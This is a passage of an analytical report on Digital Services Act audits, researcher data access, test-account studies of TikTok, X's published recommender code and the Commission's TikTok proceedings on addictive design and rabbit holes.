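The trend is weaker evidence of improvement for duties on which auditors can withhold an opinion. KPMG's three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they apparently exclude cases in which the auditor could not reach a conclusion. If auditors gave 90 positive and 10 negative opinions one year, then withheld five of the negative ones the next year with nothing changed at the companies, the negative share would fall from 10% to about 5%.

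The two rounds also covered different groups of companies, since four of the 23 services had their first audit in 2025. The totals can change when a single auditor reports differently. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article, and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty in the article. This may have exaggerated Wikipedia's move from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest share of them in 2025.

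The results for single duties are more informative.

| Duty, 2024/25 audits | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Unable to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider the recommender and other factors, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain the recommender's main parameters, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
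| Offer a feed without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative design, Article 25(1) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Notify people of decisions on their reports, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

These percentages cover so few companies that one more negative opinion on Article 34(1) would have doubled the negative share. The figures for that article are consistent with 22 reports: seven positive, ten positive with comments, one negative and four without a conclusion.

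Auditors gave negative opinions far more often on notifications than on systemic risk, but compliance on notifications is also easier to test. An auditor can check whether a notification arrived on time and included the required information. There is no equally clear test for whether a company has assessed the risk of rabbit holes well enough, so it is hard to fail a company that has a documented procedure. The difference in opinions therefore doesn't show that platforms are better at assessing systemic risk than at sending notifications.

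The auditors' comments on risk assessment also mostly concern documents and procedures. In the first round, at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new function needs a risk assessment before launch. As Albert observes, they did not say whether any particular function should have had one, which would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact". A year later, auditors again wanted better documentation for new products. KPMG also found that companies needed to do more to link their mitigation measures to measurable controls.

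No auditor gave a negative opinion on the recommender transparency duties in 2025, while the share of negative opinions in 2024 ranged from 13% to 25%. The main remaining criticism was that companies explained too little about how they weight the parameters. The improvement is in what users can read about the feed, and platforms could achieve it without changing the ranking.

One auditor gave an unnamed platform a negative opinion on the duty to avoid manipulative design, the only negative opinion on that duty, because of infinite scroll and time-limited promotional offers. This shows that an auditor can apply the DSA to features that keep people on a service without waiting for a court or the Commission.

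The overall opinions are much harsher but less informative, because a single negative opinion on any duty normally makes the whole audit negative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. KPMG writes that X's was negative because of the number of investigations, although X had no negative opinion on any single duty. The Commission's rules do not provide for that combination. KPMG also lists Stripchat and Snapchat as the only platforms without negative opinions, so its account of X is not entirely consistent.

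### Why several social networks received no opinion on risk

In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was investigating. EY left out 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG left out six, including the general duty to protect minors, in its audit of TikTok. In the second round, auditors again reached no conclusion on the risk duties for several social media platforms because of investigations.

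The auditors that gave no opinion on a duty under investigation were following a common policy. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that recommends this approach in many cases. According to Albert, the stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. He suggests that the firms also worry about being held liable if the Commission later contradicts a positive opinion.

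The auditors' argument has merit, because an opinion requires a high level of assurance, which is hard to reach when a regulator with wide powers to demand information suspects a breach. The delegated regulation also provides for cases in which auditors cannot reach a conclusion.

Holznagel replies that the DSA does not exempt duties under investigation from the audit, and he rejects several possible defences for leaving them out. Sensitive information may justify redacting the public report, but not skipping the audit. EY also could not blame a lack of cooperation, because it wrote that Facebook had imposed no limits and answered all its requests. The Commission's rules require the platform to give its auditor all the data needed for the audit, so the auditor can examine the same service as the Commission. In Holznagel's reading, an investigation should count as grounds for reasonable doubt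 and therefore lead to more testing.

His argument is stronger about the tests than about the verdict. Even if an auditor cannot responsibly say whether Facebook complied, it can still measure how often Facebook's feed repeats sensitive themes and publish the result.

In its first audit of X, FTI Consulting gave opinions on the risk duties even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Its opinions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) were negative. It found gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender, moderation, advertising and data practices. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it.

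FTI also criticised X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X had described the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving those posts up increased the risk. This objection goes beyond asking for better documentation, but FTI still based it on what X had failed to assess and did not measure how many people saw the posts.

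### Three tests of the same duty

Auditors also differ in how they test. Solarova and colleagues read four audit reports from 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and compared how the auditors had checked compliance with rules on recommenders, minors and advertising. The study did not cover the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 or FTI's report on X. The researchers had only the public versions, so some of the technical detail they did not find may be in confidential annexes.

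The audits can be compared most clearly on Article 27(3), the duty to let users switch between recommender options. On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that users' choices influenced them, but did not report by how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and use the control. The two Meta audit reports are nearly identical, as are Meta's own risk assessments for the two services.

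In its audit of TikTok, KPMG tried to establish whether changing the options had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the audited period. It reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems. TikTok's result was worse than those of the other platforms, but their auditors had applied easier tests.

From this, Solarova and colleagues conclude that audit opinions may reflect an auditor's method more than a platform's compliance. Four reports by two firms are too few to prove a general pattern, but they are enough to make rankings of platforms by audit results unreliable, because TikTok may have had worse records or KPMG may have been stricter.

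The audits test whether platforms obey the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The Meta audits based reasonable certainty on the age the user had stated, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would not count as a minor. EY wrote that YouTube's system had sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no error rate.

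### Whose benchmark is it?

Auditors need criteria to check compliance. Holznagel expected them to interpret the DSA and explain what each duty requires at a minimum. In EY's audit of Facebook, he found that the criteria were mostly the legal text, sometimes followed by Meta's own definition of an unclear term. Under its contract, EY would not give legal interpretations, and the audit report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

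The company can then do well by its own standard. For example, Facebook considers that a user "frequently" posts manifestly illegal content once they reach seven infringements in a year, and it then blocks their access in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. The audit was at least useful because it made this threshold public.

Campaigners had also complained that the feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram did not stay switched on. EY's criteria did not require the choice to last, and its report did not mention the problem. A firm that had considered the purpose of Article 38 would probably have tested whether the setting stayed on after users closed the app.

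Using a company's own benchmark can greatly affect whether an audit detects a rabbit hole. For example, if TikTok's internal limit allowed one dieting video in every two, an auditor using that limit could confirm that the system never exceeded it, even if half of a user's feed was about dieting.

The auditors' approach has real support in the Commission's delegated regulation, under which they should base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks on it, the regulation recommends the opinion "positive with comments". Holznagel thinks this can only cover ways of measuring, because the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with a company's reading of it. That is a reasonable view of the DSA, but the Commission would have to change or clarify the regulation to settle the matter.

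After the second round of audits, in 2025, KPMG still attributed the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to the articles' broad and subjective interpretation, and saw a need for more guidance. Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, had expected in its response to the Commission's consultation that platforms and auditors would share an understanding of the criteria by that round.

### Independence and X's change of auditor

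Solarova and colleagues rate the independence of the current audits as limited, because platforms select and pay the auditors and supply much of the evidence. They call the risk "audit capture", in which a firm depends so much on the companies it audits that its results become biased. Even an honest firm that hopes to keep a client for years has a reason to choose the more lenient of two defensible opinions.

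X declined to follow the systemic risk recommendations of its first auditor, FTI. It said that the Commission's investigation was still open, that the duties were uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry policy and gave no opinion where the Commission was investigating possible breaches.

Albert regards X's change of auditor as an attempt to reset the process. He infers this motive from the order of events, but companies can have legitimate reasons to change auditors. Other EU audit regimes require periodic changes to keep audit firms from becoming too close to their clients. Of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of audits by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Whatever X intended, its second audit did not follow up on the negative opinions in the first.

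Possible remedies include rotating auditors regularly and funding them publicly. Rotation alone would not have prevented what happened at X, because X chose both when to change auditors and whom to hire next. Having a public body assign the auditor would address that, but a new firm would still need time to learn how a complicated service works, and auditors would still depend on platforms for information.

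### The third round

The third annual round of audits was coming out at the start of December 2026. On 1 December, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a public library in which AI assistants can search the risk assessments, the audits and the companies' replies to their auditors, with page references. The library should make it easier to compare years, although the reports still use different methods. KPMG's count of the previous round appeared in January 2026, so a comparable count of the 2026 opinions is unlikely before early 2027.

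The new audits also cover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation for the first time (Compact, 2026). The code is voluntary, but auditors check whether the companies that signed it keep their commitments. Checking more commitments will not by itself improve how auditors test the feed.

### Starting from a risk scenario

While the Commission was drafting its rules, Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) recommended that auditors describe systemic risks in a standard way, through risk scenarios, which would give auditors a more precise question to answer. Their paper for the German think tank SNV, *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, criticized numerical scores for probability and severity. It also recommended that auditors consult affected groups, civil society and independent experts.

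Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling's method has four steps, which Solarova and colleagues list as planning, defining scenarios, developing measurements and evaluating. Applied to repeated exposure, it might work like this:

1. In planning, the auditor chooses TikTok's For You feed and talks to teenagers, parents and doctors who treat eating disorders.
2. The scenario describes who might be harmed and how. For example, a 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos to the end, and within a week such videos make up a quarter of her feed.
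3. The measurements follow from the scenario. They could include the number of teenagers whose feeds pass that level, how long this lasts, and whether pressing "not interested" reduces it.
4. In the evaluation, the auditor decides whether the scenario occurs, how serious it is and whether the company's safeguards prevent it.

A scenario like this specifies what would count as a failure, so it leaves less room for vagueness than a category such as "online engagement risks". Auditors could also use the same scenario on several platforms and get comparable results. But they will only find harms that somebody has thought to describe. Solarova and colleagues add that the method still relies on code reviews, document analysis and interface tests, which may not capture how a feed and its users influence each other.

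### Auditing what the algorithm does

Solarova and colleagues propose adding algorithmic audits, which feed a system real or simulated user behaviour and record what it recommends. The auditor turns a question into scenarios, each with a user profile and a list of actions. Bots or people then carry out the actions, and the auditor checks the recommendations for the suspected problem.

Solarova and colleagues give an example about advertising to minors. One group of simulated users is aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, and both have the same spread of interests, such as beauty, gaming and fitness. All of them use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor then counts how many advertisements match each user's interests. If minors do not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

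That last step does not follow, because a test with too few accounts could easily miss a real difference between the groups, and there would also be no difference if the platform profiled neither. Comparing minors with different interests would be a better test. If simulated 15-year-olds who like gaming keep getting gaming advertisements while those who like beauty get cosmetics ones, even when both watch the same videos, profiling is the likely explanation.

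The general approach still suits the gaps in the current audits. It tests the system's behaviour and can continue for weeks, so it could have helped with the question about TikTok that KPMG couldn't answer. It also relies less on the company's own description of its system, which may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

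Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that each platform needs its own auditing software, that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and that other researchers often cannot reproduce the results. An algorithmic audit also cannot examine a company's governance or security, so it would have to supplement the existing audits. Simulated users can record what a feed recommends, but they cannot experience slow harms such as lost sleep or unhappiness.

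Official auditors could avoid some of these problems, since the platform must give them access to its data, staff and test environments. They could take a representative sample of real teenage accounts, rather than use bots, and count how often similar videos on sensitive themes follow one another. They could repeat the count every year with the same definition.

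## What can outside researchers find out?

Researchers outside the platforms could make the same count if they had the data. Article 40 of the DSA lets them request public posts through one procedure and internal records through another. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications for internal records opened, regulators had not approved any of them. Apart from the randomised experiments described earlier, outsiders therefore still rely mostly on methods that need no regulator's approval, such as test accounts, donated viewing histories and, at X, published source code.

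### Public data and internal data

Article 40(12) covers data publicly accessible on the platform, such as posts and their likes. A researcher applies to the company, which decides on the application itself and must give access without undue delay, in real time where technically possible. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that this right has existed since 2023. According to the European Commission's answers to researchers' questions (2025), applicants must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks.

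Article 40(4) covers non-public data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that Victor Alamercery of the European Commission mentioned two more at an event in Paris on 17 November 2026: individual users' exposure to certain content and the results of algorithm tests. Researchers using this route must work for a research organisation, and a national regulator, not the platform, vets their applications.

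Outside researchers can use public data to count how many dieting videos people posted last month and how many likes each one got. Public data doesn't show how many of those videos a particular 14-year-old saw, or whether she searched for them or the feed recommended them, which researchers need to know to study rabbit holes.

### How a request for internal data works

The Commission set out the detailed rules in a delegated act adopted in July 2025, and the online application portal opened on 28 October 2025. A university team might want to know, for example, whether TikTok's dispersion prevents long runs of dieting videos in teenagers' feeds.

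1. The team describes the data it wants, for instance the weekly share of dieting videos in the feeds of a random sample of teenage users. It explains why it needs this data and how it will keep it secure, then applies through the portal.
2. The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For TikTok this is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team can also apply through the coordinator in its own country, but that coordinator only gives an opinion. The decision should take no more than 80 working days, or 16 weeks.
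3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and the way the team will get access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on two grounds only: that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide. A legal briefing on Mondaq also describes a mediation stage.
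5. The team gets access, often through a secure environment in which it can analyse the data without taking it away. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* suggests the company's own Virtual Compute Environment or Dropbox, but the Irish regulator chooses. It can also end the access later if the team no longer meets the conditions.

Because of the first ground in step 4, vetted researchers can use the procedure only to study what the company has already decided to record. If TikTok has never kept a holdout group or surveyed teenagers about their sleep, it can truthfully answer that it has no such data, and Article 40 does not seem to require it to collect any.

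Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?*, a 2026 paper on online propaganda, cites earlier work by Botero Arcila and colleagues and warns that researchers who don't know enough to specify the data they need may be unable to meet the requirement to show necessity. Platforms are supposed to help by publishing catalogues of their internal data. TikTok's catalogue, for example, has a heading for "Public health, minors, and well-being". But Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, considers the catalogues underdeveloped and very superficial so far, according to Bruns's notes on her September 2026 lecture (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

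Platforms can edit these catalogues at any time without announcing what they changed. GESIS's *Data Catalogue Monitor*, which regularly copies them, had recorded 655 changes across 25 platforms by 19 August 2026 and classed 45 of the changes as significant. If a team spends months preparing an application, the description of the dataset it planned to use may change before it applies.

### One refusal in detail

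In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what happened to the application they submitted on the day the portal opened. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how payments to creators had spread political content on TikTok around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, and for internal data on reshares outside the platform, reported content and moderators' guidelines.

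The researchers applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to cover the procedure, but Irish law governed the decision. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed on five of seven points. For example, the team had not justified the data and time periods well enough or shown that it met the security requirements. Its members worked full-time at universities, but the team failed to prove that they were eligible researchers because some documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

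Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, since they applied before most of the official guidance came out and partly to test the procedure. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case brought by a university, involving its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That is sensible advice for a large university, but a small team studying eating disorders may not have such staff. The regulator also has good reason to be cautious, because a list of every video a teenager watched late at night can reveal a great deal about her.

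### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, the only official total, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Alamercery said at the time that no researcher had obtained access, but that regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start, as Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In a lecture on 16 September, Weller said there were still no approvals. Alliancy's account of Alamercery's talk in November gives no figure. There is no official count of refusals, though there was at least one, in Goanta and Iamnitchi's case.

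There is also no public sign that any application concerned recommender logs, internal experiments or holdout groups. The European Commission's summary lists illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features among the themes, and says most applications concerned social media. Some could still involve the feed, because there were 49 applications and only a short list of examples. Researchers want such data, and according to Weller, they asked for the results of platforms' A/B tests while the rules were being discussed.

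Part of the delay arises because much of the work falls to the regulator in Dublin. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Weller adds that coordinators question applicants over several rounds before considering approval, and that a team comparing platforms must apply separately for each one. The lack of approvals in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the route will never work, but it does mean that vetted researchers contributed nothing to the first three years of risk assessments and audits.

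### The fight over public data

Access to public data should be simpler, but the European Commission has had to enforce the duty to provide it against several companies. The Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress. On 24 October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the duty. It suspected that their burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The investigation of TikTok's data access was still open that December, according to *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

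X's case went further, and on 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for its failures on researcher access (Stravato Emes, 2026, *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*). The rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. Researchers whose requests were accepted received roughly what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month, as Marsh and Seiling point out, so the dispute was not about confidential data.

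The decision also gave the Commission's answers to several practical questions. X had turned down researchers who could not prove that the data would serve only to study systemic risks. The Commission replied that researchers don't have to prove the data could serve only one purpose, the German news site Netzpolitik reports in *Digital Services Act*. It considers a wait of more than two months an undue delay. It also says eligible researchers may scrape (automatically collect) public posts without asking the platform first.

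X's first set of remedies was inadequate, and the Commission accepted a revised one on 15 July 2026. The company promised to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping, speed up its vetting, and give them free use of its API, the interface through which programs retrieve data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that this will last. X promised that eligible researchers would not be "excluded in error", which implies that earlier refusals were mistakes, yet an independent tracker of applications had not recorded any researcher getting direct access from X. The European Board for Digital Services called the planned changes partially adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has six months to carry out the plan before an external audit, so nobody could yet judge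 the results in early December 2026.

Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data without quotas until 30 June so it could study the Hungarian election. According to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), the court recognised an enforceable right for researchers and let them sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case over the German election because it sued too late. German courts expect anyone seeking an urgent order to act within a month or two.

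That requirement suits research on elections better than research on slow harms. Election data is much less useful after the vote, while a team that wants to follow hostility on X for five years would struggle to show that it needs an order this month. EU case law has also not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court, according to an October 2026 update by Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*).

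### What approved researchers get

Approval rates differ a lot between companies. In notes on another talk, Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission put X's acceptance rate even lower, at 4.7%, probably because the two counts cover different applications, but both place X among the most restrictive platforms.

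Even researchers whom TikTok approves get incomplete data. Stravato Emes cites analyses in which research APIs left out about a quarter of the videos that users saw on TikTok's For You feed, and about half of what they saw on Instagram's Explore feed. In other audits, 17.7% to 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks. Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that the platforms later remove.

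Missing posts can bias research because posts that break the rules or embarrass their creators are more likely to disappear. Suppose a team tries to reconstruct a year of one teenager's video feed, but a fifth of the videos are gone. If 5% of the remaining videos are about extreme dieting, the team will report 5%. If 15% of the missing videos were also about extreme dieting, the true share was 7%. The longer a harm takes to develop, the more of the relevant posts will have disappeared before anyone looks for it, unless researchers collect posts as they appear.

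### Test accounts on TikTok

Amnesty International avoided all of these procedures in its October 2025 test of TikTok in France, which used three manually operated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, two girls and one boy. Within five minutes, before the researchers had signalled any interest, each feed had included videos about sadness or disillusionment. The researchers then watched such videos, and the feeds filled up with them. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. Amnesty International reports that, over three to four hours, the accounts also received videos that romanticised suicide.

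A second experiment, with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, used automated accounts, also registered as 13-year-olds in France, whose watch histories contained different amounts of sad or depressive video. TikTok's system more than doubled the share of such videos it recommended when the histories contained them. This design is stronger than the manual one because varying the watch histories and then observing the feed makes it easier to attribute the change to the recommender. The doubling is less alarming if the starting share was low, since a rise from 2% to 4% would hardly produce a rabbit hole.

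Amnesty International sent TikTok its main findings and received no reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had published an earlier test of this kind in 2022. TikTok responded to that one by saying that the accounts' behaviour did not reflect how real people use the app.

A test account that watches every sad video to the end sends the recommender a much clearer signal than most real teenagers would, because they also skip sad videos, follow friends, search for football and put the phone down. Test accounts therefore can't establish how many teenagers get the kind of feed such an account receives. Stravato Emes also notes that small differences in session length or in the first videos watched can lead researchers to quite different conclusions about the same platform.

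Despite this objection, the tests do show how the feed responds to a user who keeps watching sad videos. A depressed 13-year-old may well do that, and the DSA specifically requires TikTok to consider minors and mental well-being. Three accounts also provide somewhat more evidence than it seems. If only 37% of accounts used in this way ended up with such a feed, and the three accounts were independent, all three would do so just 5% of the time, so the real proportion is probably higher. If one in a hundred of 10 million teenage users watched like this, and the feed reacted in the same way for 37% of them, 37,000 would be affected.

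The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but TikTok could replace it with a real one. If test accounts are unrepresentative, the company could show this by publishing the share of real accounts whose viewing comes close to the pattern Amnesty International used. Researchers could partly address the problem themselves by programming test accounts with viewing histories donated by teenagers.

### Histories that users donate

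In a data donation, users request a copy of their own data under EU data protection law and pass it on to researchers. The platform can't refuse the researchers, because it never deals with them. The records also come from real people, so TikTok's objection to test accounts doesn't apply. Stravato Emes credits two well-known projects that collected data from the user's side, Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* and The Markup's *Citizen Browser*, with insights into recommendation patterns that research APIs could not provide.

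The copies are often poor, however. TikTok's list a link to each video and the time it was viewed, but don't include the video or much information about it. Once a link expires, a researcher can no longer tell what the video was about. The viewing times remain, so even an incomplete history can show whether someone's use after midnight increased over a year. These times may be the best evidence about lost sleep that outsiders can get without the platform's cooperation.

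The people who donate their histories are also volunteers. Someone who worries about their own use may be more willing to take part, or too embarrassed to do so. A history also covers only what the platform served, not how it affected the user, as Stravato Emes stresses.

### What X's published code contains

X was the first very large platform to publish substantial parts of its recommender's code, in 2023 and again in a major update in 2025. It did so voluntarily, and in 2023 it presented the release as a way for outsiders to work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested how far that is possible. Such studies are very rare; a review of 176 algorithm audits cited in the paper included only one that had inspected source code, and it concerned news apps.

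X's release has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished For You timeline, tracing each decision to the components and data behind it. At each step they checked that the live system could reach the code, because the release still contains unused parts from 2023. Without this check, they would have mistaken 36 references in old code for gaps in the current system. They sorted their findings into four classes.

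| Class | What an outsider can establish | Example at X |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its numbers | The formula that scales an account's reputation from 0 to 100 |
| II | The rule, but not the numbers in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow; the default factor is 0.75, but X can override it |
| III | That a decision happens and what it produces | The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
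| IV | Only a name | An internal list of "evergreen" posts |

Tracing the system through the release led 13 times to a model, service, list or setting that the live system depends on but the release omits. The components that filter and rank posts, which matter most for a study of harm, were in the two least visible classes. The 2025 update reduced visibility further by giving Grok a role in moderation, labelling and ranking without disclosing its instructions or internal workings.

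The missing weights matter because changing them can reverse the order of two posts, as in the earlier example with two videos. In 2023 a researcher found weights in X's documentation that counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, which would favour posts that provoke people into replying. Without the current weights, someone reading the formula can't tell whether X's feed still favours such posts.

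Bekavac and Mayer also point to a more basic problem, that outsiders cannot confirm that the company runs the code it publishes. Researchers studying a harm that develops slowly also need to know when the system changed. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines in a single block, so they can compare the system before and after but cannot follow the smaller adjustments in between.

Vetted researchers might one day get better material, possibly including source code. Article 40(4) doesn't exclude it, but the DSA doesn't name it either, and a platform would very likely object that its code is a trade secret. A dated list of ranking weights would be much easier to supply than the full code and more useful for most questions about engagement.

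### Which slow harms each route could reveal, and when

| Route | What it could reveal | Delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How quickly a feed narrows around a theme | Hours to weeks | How many real users this happens to |
| Public data | Whether posts and headlines become more hostile over the years | Up to two months for access, then as long as the trend takes | Who saw the posts |
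| Donated histories | Growing late-night use or repetition in one person's feed | Weeks or months, but the records reach back in time | People who don't volunteer; videos behind expired links |
| Published code | Changes in which engagement signals count | Whenever the company publishes | Weights, and any effect on users |
| Vetted access | Exposure by age group; results of long internal experiments | Four months for a decision on paper; no approvals in the first ten months | Anything the company never recorded |

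The two-month figure for public data is the Commission's limit for undue delay, and companies have often exceeded it. Public data is still the best source for studying how creators gradually adapt to what a feed rewards, a kind of slow harm that experiments on individual users miss. If newspapers write angrier headlines year after year, anyone with a good archive can measure the trend. It is harder to show that the feed caused it, since politics may have become angrier for other reasons. A ranking change with a known date would help, because researchers could check whether headlines changed soon afterwards on that platform and not elsewhere.

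Vetted access takes the longest to obtain but could save researchers the most time afterwards. For example, a platform might have kept a holdout group on an older feed since early 2025. A team that obtained the results in 2027 would learn the two-year effect on late-night use immediately, instead of starting its own comparison and waiting until 2029. But researchers don't yet know which platforms have such groups, and the data will include little about well-being unless the company surveyed the users.

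A research team could in principle fill that gap by recruiting its own panel, surveying the members for a year or two, and requesting their exposure records with their consent. The panel would have to be large. Under the formula from the worked example on a year-long test, comparing 500 heavily exposed users with 500 others would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, more than three times the 0.05 assumed there. Detecting 0.05 would take about 12,500 people who keep answering the survey. The team would also need to survey everyone at the start and track changes, because the heavily exposed users might already have been unhappier.

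## What has the European Commission found when it investigated feeds itself?

The Commission can demand a platform's internal data, whereas researchers need a regulator's approval to see it. In preliminary findings in 2026, it accused TikTok, Instagram and Facebook of failing to assess or reduce the harm their feeds may do. By early December 2026 the Commission had published no final decision on a social network's feed under Articles 34 and 35. The only company it had fined for a poor risk assessment was Temu, an online marketplace.

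### From a request for information to a decision

The Commission usually starts a case with a request for information under Article 67. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (Jóźwiak, 2025) dates the first requests to October 2023, when the Commission wrote to Meta, TikTok and X soon after receiving their first risk assessments. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings under Article 66. It can also interview people and inspect a company's premises.

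Before the Commission can decide that a company broke the law, it must send the company preliminary findings under Article 73, explaining what it thinks went wrong and what should change. The company may then read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding under Article 71. Otherwise the Commission either drops the accusation or adopts a non-compliance decision, usually with a fine.

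Few of the Commission's requests for information lead to preliminary findings. By late November 2025, Jóźwiak had counted more than 70 requests, 14 proceedings, preliminary findings in six of those proceedings, and two decisions that closed cases with commitments from the platforms. The Commission issued its first fine, against X, nine days after she published her count.

All 14 proceedings included suspected breaches of the risk duties, but the Commission had made preliminary findings on those duties only against the marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. Jóźwiak called these findings "low-hanging regulatory fruit". They are easier to reach because product law already defines what makes a charger unsafe, while no law defines how many sad videos in a row are too many.

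### One case against TikTok, in five parts

The Commission opened its main case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Thierry Breton, the commissioner then in charge, said the Commission had first analysed TikTok's risk assessment and its replies to information requests, according to Qubit's *Addiktív algoritmusa miatt indul uniós vizsgálat a TikTokkal szemben* (2024). This first-round assessment was less than six months old at the time, and it was of some use to the regulator nine months before the public could read it.

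From the beginning, the TikTok case covered addictive design and rabbit holes, the protection of minors, the public archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropská komise vyšetřuje TikTok*. The Commission has since published separate findings on each part.

| Part of the case | Preliminary findings | Time since the case opened |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising archive | May 2025 | About 15 months |
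| Researchers' access to public data | October 2025 | 20 months |
| Addictive design | 6 February 2026 | 718 days, or just under two years |
| Protection of minors | July 2026 | 29 months |
| Rabbit holes | 6 November 2026 | 991 days, or about two years and eight and a half months |

TikTok settled the part on advertising in December 2025 with binding commitments. It had received no fine by 24 November 2026, when Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reviewed the case. The two parts on how a feed affects its users took much longer. The Commission may have finished the advertising part first because an advertising archive either contains the required information or doesn't.

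### February 2026: addictive design

The European Commission's first findings about the feed covered four TikTok features that keep people in the app: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features constantly "reward" users with new videos and can put them in "autopilot mode", which may weaken their self-control.

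The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. It criticised TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok can get both figures from its own logs, so this criticism is harder to answer than a complaint that it failed to measure something difficult, such as loneliness.

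The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective because the screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and add little friction, and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. The internal study in which most users skipped TikTok's break videos within five seconds gives some support to the criticism of the screen-time tools.

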